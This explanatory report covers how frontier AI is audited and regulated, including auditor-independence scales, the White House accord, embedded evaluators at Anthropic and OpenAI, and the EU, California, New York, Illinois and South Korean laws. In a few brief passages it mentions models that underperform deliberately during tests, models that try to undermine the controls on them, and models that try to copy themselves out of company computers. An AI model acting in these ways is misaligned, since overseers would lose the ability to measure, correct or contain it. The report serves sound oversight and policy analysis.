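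The first scale rates who controls the auditor. A team that reviews its own work gets 0, a separate firm paid by the audited company gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. The second rates whether the auditor shares technology with the system it is checking. Auditors increasingly use AI to read logs and transcripts, and an AI auditor from the same model family as the system gets 0, because the two are likely to miss the same problems. On the third scale, an AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its provider could rewrite get 1. Signed records get 2 if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal later changes. A 3 also requires hardware that certifies the records as they are made.

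The shared-technology scale is the least familiar, and Ghanem and Al-Bander support it with simple mathematics. If the system and its auditor each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a given fault is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If each misses 10% of faults, both miss the same 1% when their misses are unrelated and the same 10% when their misses always coincide.

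Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, a group of *n* auditors provides only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, if two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, about 5% of faults would get past both, compared with 1% if the reviewers were independent. The judges were rating AI-written text, so the correlation in real audits could be quite different.

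An audit's overall grade is its lowest score on the three scales, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems.

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's tests for hacking ability were sound and that the developer followed its own release rules. The auditor spent four months rerunning a sample of the tests, reading the release records and interviewing staff, which makes this an AAL-2 audit. The developer chose and paid the auditor, who used another company's AI model to read the transcripts and took the records from the developer's own servers. Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote their scales for audits of AI agents, but the scales are fairly easy to apply to this claim.

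| Version of the audit | Control of auditor | Shared technology | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A regulator appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The auditor reads transcripts with the developer's own model | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The developer signs its records and an outsider holds their fingerprints | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

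The original audit falls short of the high-risk minimum despite its depth, and changing who pays would not fix that, because the developer could still have altered the logs. The lowest-score rule is harsh, since an auditor appointed by a regulator gets the same 1 as an auditor picked by the developer, despite surely being more trustworthy. The rule also assumes that a 1 on one scale is about as bad as a 1 on another, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge is a choice rather than a finding. The three separate scores are probably more useful than the overall grade, since they show what to improve next.

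Authentic evidence may still be incomplete. A developer could give auditors genuine records of every test on its public model but nothing about its internal models. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

### When the audited company pays

A company that hires its own auditor can decide not to rehire it. Contracts can forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work or access to the next model. Financial auditing had this problem for decades. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

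Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but a government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, which would show whether the first team's conclusions depended on who was paying.

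They also recommend cooling-off periods, during which people who leave an AI company can't audit it and auditors can't take jobs there. This is sensible, but only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI, and long waiting periods would keep out many of the best qualified. As a compromise, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

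Having few clients can also threaten an auditor's independence. In other professions, the threat usually arises when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. For a $1 million audit to stay below 15%, the auditor would need total fees of about $6.7 million. A large accounting firm can manage this easily, but the specialist nonprofits that know how to test the models may not. Partnerships between the two kinds of firm could help if the specialists keep control of the technical conclusions.

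The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. A regulator could collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors, so that no company could choose a lenient auditor or punish a strict one. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer that covers at most $20 billion of damage has no financial reason to distinguish a $20 billion disaster from a $2 trillion one. A levy therefore seems better suited to the gravest risks. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular method, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

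Auditors may also need some legal protection. If one failed audit could lead to a lawsuit for more than the auditor's total assets, the auditor would be wise to refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as this doesn't free both the developer and the auditor of responsibility for the same harm.

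### The White House accord

The main American commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among them. The accord describes four layers of control:

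1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

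The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also leaves open who counts as independent, what the auditor must test, and whether anyone has to publish the results. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Under the accord, Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO*, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow set of tests and receive a favourable report. Another developer could pay for a demanding audit, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does leave this gap.

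The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes.

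These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Its auditor might also start work a month before the company has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

### The first evaluators inside the companies

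Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only signatories that have named their outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying their work supports its commitments under the accord. No one outside the companies is required to judge whether this work amounts to an audit.

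METR has the deepest access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk team. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. SecureBio, by contrast, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

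This arrangement could provide much of the access that AAL-2 requires. Brundage and colleagues also list embedded auditors as one way to monitor continuously, which higher levels require. But METR would still have trouble detecting a secret that Anthropic's staff were determined to keep, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two have a joint business. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to want customers to trust Claude. Other evaluators have signed an open letter objecting to such ties.

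OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

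In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it harder for the team to hear from worried engineers, which is one of the main advantages of working on site. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

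Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme is welcome but doesn't keep Altman's promise. That seems right. But OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access, so readers should at least be able to judge how far to trust Apollo's conclusions.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering whether to require outside audits. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a text released for comment before it becomes a bill. It proposed audits of frontier developers every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. They then split the draft into separate bills for different committees.

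The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23. The audit schedule and fines above come from the June draft and may not apply to this bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by licensed "independent verification organizations". Licensing would fill one of the largest gaps in the accord, because an authority that grants licences can set standards for auditors and remove those that don't meet them. The EU already authorises private "notified bodies" to check products such as medical devices. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for external evaluators, if developers can find qualified ones.

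By mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a full House vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, said outside auditing had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Other parts of the package are more contentious. According to Trahan's office, the bill would move frontier safety law from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government. Illinois already requires outside evaluation, and a weaker federal requirement could replace it.

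### A compulsory audit in New York City

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since 2023. Its Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

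Under Local Law 144, the auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply, although other laws against discrimination continue to apply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that a human still makes the real decision, in which case it doesn't need an audit. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

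The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

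A law on frontier models would avoid part of this problem, because only a few well-known companies build them. But waiting for complaints would work even worse, because people outside an AI company may never learn that it skipped a test before using a model internally, whereas a rejected job applicant at least knows that the employer made a decision. New York's department has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include looking for violations itself and improving how it handles complaints.

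## What do the laws on frontier models require before release?

Laws in the EU, California and South Korea already apply to developers of frontier models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. They impose duties to disclose information, to assess risks, or to achieve a safety result. For a bridge builder, a duty to disclose would mean publishing the results of any load tests, a duty to assess would mean running the tests, and a duty to achieve a result would mean building a bridge that can hold 40 tonnes. The laws contain many duties to disclose and some to assess, but they rarely require a particular result.

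### The EU's steps before release

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. These duties have applied since August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing them on August 2, 2026.

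As CSIS points out, the Act states the four duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety and security part into ten commitments. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Following the Code is the standard way for a company to show that it has obeyed the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof.

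A developer's first duty usually arises before the model is finished. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's threshold for training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer may argue that the model isn't among the most capable and should be exempt from the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

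Signatories also need an approved safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives it unredacted. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. This could give officials months of warning, which a report submitted at release would rarely do.

The developer then identifies the model's risks. The Code lists four that every signatory must consider:

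- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario might describe a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

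The next step is testing, where Samwald and colleagues address several of the weaknesses that make a model look safer than it is. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in use and try to prevent it from deliberately underperforming. The developer must then estimate how probable and severe each harm is, though it can use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

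The Code recommends giving evaluation teams enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. METR had ten for its review of Mythos 5.1. The 20 days are only an example, so a developer that allows less time has not automatically broken its commitment, but it would have to explain why the shorter period was enough.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The Code comes closest to requiring a safety result in its rule on whether a developer may proceed. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it.

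However, the developer writes the criteria. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level higher than the model has reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous at 80% on a hacking test, and its past tests have understated models' scores by up to 10 points. It might require stronger safeguards at 70%.

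These rules address a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in every company's framework. But the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe. One developer could accept a risk that another rejects, and both could comply if each justified its criteria well enough to satisfy the AI Office.

The Code is more specific about theft. Each signatory sets a "security goal" specifying which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers. They must also include outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and good equipment. This roughly matches SL3 on the RAND scale, so the minimum doesn't explicitly include the hacking agencies of leading states. This commitment doesn't require a developer to protect a model if anyone can already download a more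 capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little.

### The report to the AI Office

The developer brings all this together in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also describe who decided to proceed, how they decided, and what the developer plans to do with the model over the next six months.

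The report must contain all the test results that help explain the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. An official who reads the samples might notice a grading mistake, such as refusals that the developer counted as a lack of ability.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model reaches the EU market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The public could be using a model for three weeks before any official sees the full test results. Even when the report arrives on time, the developer doesn't need to have it approved before release.

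Developers also have to keep the report current. If a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines its case for safety, such as by giving it new tools, it must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This addresses the problem of tests that describe an older version. Reports on the company's most capable models must generally be updated at least every six months.

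The public sees much less because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### When a developer can skip outside evaluators

The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. CSIS reports that companies objected that this goes beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code, argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

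The compromise allowed two exceptions. Under one, a developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a company wants to sell a smaller and cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. Paying them to test it again might be a waste of scarce expertise. To use this exemption for a particular risk, the company must show that:

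- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk

The exemption is sensible, but its conditions have gaps. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if it never went through the full assessment, unless the developer has reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. A new model also counts as scoring "no higher" than the old one if both score 100% on a hacking test, even though the new model may be much better at hacking. The developer must still consider other evidence that the new model is more dangerous, but finding such evidence is one of the main reasons to hire outside evaluators.

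Small increases in capability could also accumulate. Once an exempt model has completed the rest of the assessment and the AI Office has its report, the Code seems to allow the developer to use that model as the reference for the next one. After several such steps, the latest model could be noticeably more capable than the last one that outsiders tested.

### Developers that have not signed

Meta has not signed the Code, but it must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". In guidance quoted by Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. If it used only its own staff to test a model for hacking ability, for example, it would have to explain how this fulfilled the Act's duty to evaluate the model.

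Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, asking about matters such as security and outside evaluations. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects developers either to sign the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If this reading is right, the Code is voluntary mainly in that companies may choose how to meet its standards.

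### California's published frameworks

California's S.B. 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, relies much more on public disclosure than the EU does. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework on its website describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally.

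A company can describe its approach to a subject even if that approach is poor. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. Under the final law, a large developer only has to disclose how much outsiders took part in its assessments, and it can lawfully report that they took no part.

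The second document is a transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release each new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers have to include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large ones also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card counts, so a company that already publishes a long test report may have little to add. Outsiders can learn a lot from the report, but they have no chance to object before release if it is published the same day.

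Many of the EU's most detailed reporting duties apply only if a model reaches the market, but California's S.B. 53 directly addresses models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

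A company could begin using a powerful new model the day after sending a summary, and the state might not learn of it until the next summary three months later. That is a long time in this industry; Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and tested its successor within three months.

### How a company's promise becomes binding

Two provisions of S.B. 53 make a company's published promises legally binding. One requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The other allows the state's attorney general to seek a penalty if the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The state therefore has to prove only that the developer didn't do what its framework promised, and doesn't have to decide what a good framework says.

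The US Federal Trade Commission has long applied a similar idea to privacy, treating a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers. S.B. 53 goes further, because large AI developers can't avoid the duty by publishing no policy. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

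A law that holds developers to their own frameworks can treat two developers differently even if they test their models identically. If both arrange 50 hours of outside red teaming before a release, one that promised at least 200 hours in its framework has broken the law, while one that promised "appropriate" testing probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would tell both to write "appropriate" next time. Such a law therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company.

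The first company could also lower its promise to 50 hours. S.B. 53 requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but does not require anyone to agree that the reasons are good.

Even so, this is considerably better than a voluntary promise, because before 2026 a company that quietly skipped a promised test risked mainly embarrassment. The approach also suits a fast-changing field, since a company can commit to a new test as soon as researchers invent it, without waiting for the legislature.

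### What happened to New York's ban

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to test for such a risk before release. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the bill didn't specify how much risk was unreasonable.

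Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the final version closely follows California's law. The final version drops the ban and the explicit duty to test.

Developers had a fair complaint about the word "unreasonable". When courts decide whether a driver or a doctor took an unreasonable risk, they can draw on many earlier cases and a fairly clear idea of what careful drivers and doctors do. They have almost nothing comparable for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Still, the ban would have limited what a developer could release regardless of what it had promised, which none of the three state laws now does.

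The final RAISE Act differs from S.B. 53 in several ways:

- **Rules.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations. California relies mainly on recommendations to its legislature when definitions need updating.
- **Registration.** Large developers must file a statement about their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the program.
- **Incidents.** Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
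- **Whistleblowers.** The Act contains no protections for employees who report dangers, while California's law does.

METR says that New York requires more detail in the frameworks than California does, but Gluck finds the two states' requirements almost identical. The one difference Gluck notes is that New York asks how a company "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" each one. Gluck doubts that this wording makes much practical difference.

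The new office's power to write rules could matter more than the law's wording. If the office found most companies' descriptions of biological testing too vague to be useful, it might be able to specify what a description has to include. It is too early to say how far the office will go, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that its guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of risk from internal use.

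New York will also have more people to read the safety frameworks companies submit, which are of little use if nobody qualified reviews them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review the frameworks.

### Illinois and South Korea

Illinois's S.B. 315 also resembles California's law, but it adds a yearly independent audit. Although the law takes effect in January 2027, the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start on January 1, 2028. Congress could replace all three state laws before then.

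METR calls the Illinois audit procedural because the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe, so a company that perfectly followed a weak framework should pass.

The Illinois audit addresses a weakness in California's approach, where outsiders usually can't see whether a company kept its promises. In the red-teaming example, an Illinois auditor could ask for the records and find that the first company had done 50 hours instead of 200. Auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee can't depend on the findings. They must report material departures from the law's requirements, give the reasons for them, and recommend corrections. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

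South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, covers AI much more broadly than the American state laws. It requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty to assess risks doesn't depend on what a company has promised, but the Act doesn't specify how far developers must reduce them.

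### The duties compared

| Law | Disclose | Assess | Reach a safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly to the AI Office | Yes | Reduce risks and provide "adequate" security, with no fixed level |
| EU Code, for signatories | Full report to the AI Office; limited public summaries | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Proceed only if risks are acceptable by the developer's own justified criteria |
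| California | Framework and model reports to the public; internal-use summaries to the state | As the developer's framework provides | Only what the developer has promised |
| New York | As in California, plus registration | As in California, though regulators can add rules | Only what the developer has promised |
| Illinois | As in California, plus registration and, from 2028, audit reports | As in California, with an audit of procedures | Only what the developer has promised |
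| South Korea | To the ministry | Yes | Reduce risks, with no fixed level |

The American entries under "assess" are debatable. METR reasons that Illinois does require risk assessments, because developers have to publish summaries of the assessments that their frameworks call for. The same reasoning should apply in California and New York. Developers can't summarize assessments they haven't done, but their frameworks still determine which assessments they have to carry out and how thorough those are.

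### Is disclosure enough for now?

The argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators don't yet know what else to require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes S.B. 53 as a way to gather evidence for future rules without holding back a valuable technology. If a 2024 law had set a maximum score on a particular hacking test, that limit would probably be useless by now, and it could do harm if companies concentrated on passing the test.

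Disclosure also puts pressure on the least open companies while placing little burden on the most open ones. A 2025 Future of Life Institute index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Under S.B. 53, a large developer has to publish a document that shows outsiders if it does little testing. Researchers can then compare companies, and employees can report specific published claims that they know are false.

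But disclosure works best when the person reading the information also bears the risk. Someone with a nut allergy can avoid a biscuit after reading its label. A person who might die in an attack planned with a model's help can't protect themselves by reading the model's system card, and may never have used the model. Business customers can choose a safer supplier, but most care more about whether the model works well and keeps their own data safe.

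Brookings also asks whether the reports will become boilerplate. This seems likely for at least some companies, since S.B. 53 gives them a reason to avoid precise commitments. In the law's opening findings, California's legislators acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". But S.B. 53 doesn't impose a general duty to do so, so the state can't use it to penalize a developer for following a careless framework.

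The EU's duties are stronger but have a related weakness. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power a company used and what its tests found. The AI Office already receives far more information than California does, so checking that information would probably be the most useful next step.

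Whether disclosure is enough for now depends on how long states rely on it. California's S.B. 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who and what the law covers. It doesn't require anyone to recommend how safe a frontier model should be, or set a date for deciding. Starting with disclosure is easier to defend in New York, where a regulator may be able to make rules based on what it learns, than in California, where the legislature would have to pass another law.

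## How are medical, hiring and other high-stakes uses checked?

Laws on frontier models impose duties based on how capable a model is, but most older safety law and much of the law on AI impose them based on what a product will be used for. Suppose a job applicant uses a language model to tailor a CV, and the employer uses the same model to rank applicants. The European Commission's draft examples for hiring tools put the employer's tool under the EU's high-risk rules, but not the applicant's. If a company built the same model into software that reads chest scans, medical-device law would apply as well.

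Regulating AI by use is appealing because testers know what to test. A hiring tool has to rank applicants accurately and fairly, so testers don't need to check whether it can also attack a web browser.

### Which uses count as high-risk?

An AI system can be classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first applies to a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Many medical devices fall under this rule. The second applies to systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit, policing and biometric identification.

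Classification depends heavily on the system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, classifies its own product under the supervision of national authorities.

Some systems in the listed areas are exempt because they do only a narrow task. The Commission's examples exempt software that schedules interviews but not software that scores or ranks candidates. Ranking software is covered even when a recruiter can overrule it, as long as the ranking is a main input to the decision. Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, an employer can avoid an audit by deciding that a human makes the real choice.

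These examples arrived late. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission had to publish its guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the draft came out on May 19. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

### One hiring tool, step by step

A tool that compares CVs with a job description and shows recruiters the five best matches is high-risk, so once the rules apply, its vendor has to complete several steps before selling it.

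Checking starts with risk management, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor has to identify the harms the tool could cause in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the tool against measures chosen beforehand. One danger is that the tool learns from past decisions that favoured men and so ranks women lower.

The vendor's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. But even representative data can include too few people from a small group to reveal bias against them. Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 1,000 past applicants, 20 of whom (2%) have a disability, and the tool recommends 30% of applicants overall. The margin of error on the rate for disabled applicants is about 20 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20)), so a tool that recommended only 20% of them could easily look fair. With 1,000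 disabled applicants, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

To measure such a gap, the vendor has to know who is disabled, and EU privacy law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act makes an exception that lets a provider use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The provider must delete the data afterwards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to more companies.

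The vendor then writes technical documentation, builds in automatic logs, and tells employers what the tool can't do reliably. It must also design the tool so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and override it. A tool can meet this requirement for human oversight and still get little oversight in practice, because a recruiter with 500 applications and a shortlist of five may never open the other 495.

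The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The vendor of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks its design and development process.

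If the vendor is satisfied that the tool meets EU law, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The mark is the vendor's own claim, and no official needs to have seen the tool. Before selling the tool, the vendor also registers itself and the tool in an EU database, as the European Commission's *Article 49* sets out.

A vendor that considers its tool exempt must register too, and must keep a written assessment that authorities can request. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but lawmakers kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. They were right to keep it, because officials can use the register to find companies that claim to be exempt and ask them why.

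### When must an outsider check the system?

For some systems, a notified body must do the assessment. This is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for the uses listed in Annex III, and product law governs the rest.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
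| Hiring, exam-scoring or credit-scoring tool | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system that does not, or for which no standards exist | A notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public supervisory authority |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | A notified body, under medical-device law |

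Self-assessment for hiring tools is the weakest part of this system. The vendor selling the tool also decides whether its data are representative enough, and a rejected applicant has no way to check. But the vendor must produce and sign evidence, which an authority can later use against it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

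### Why the EU moved the dates

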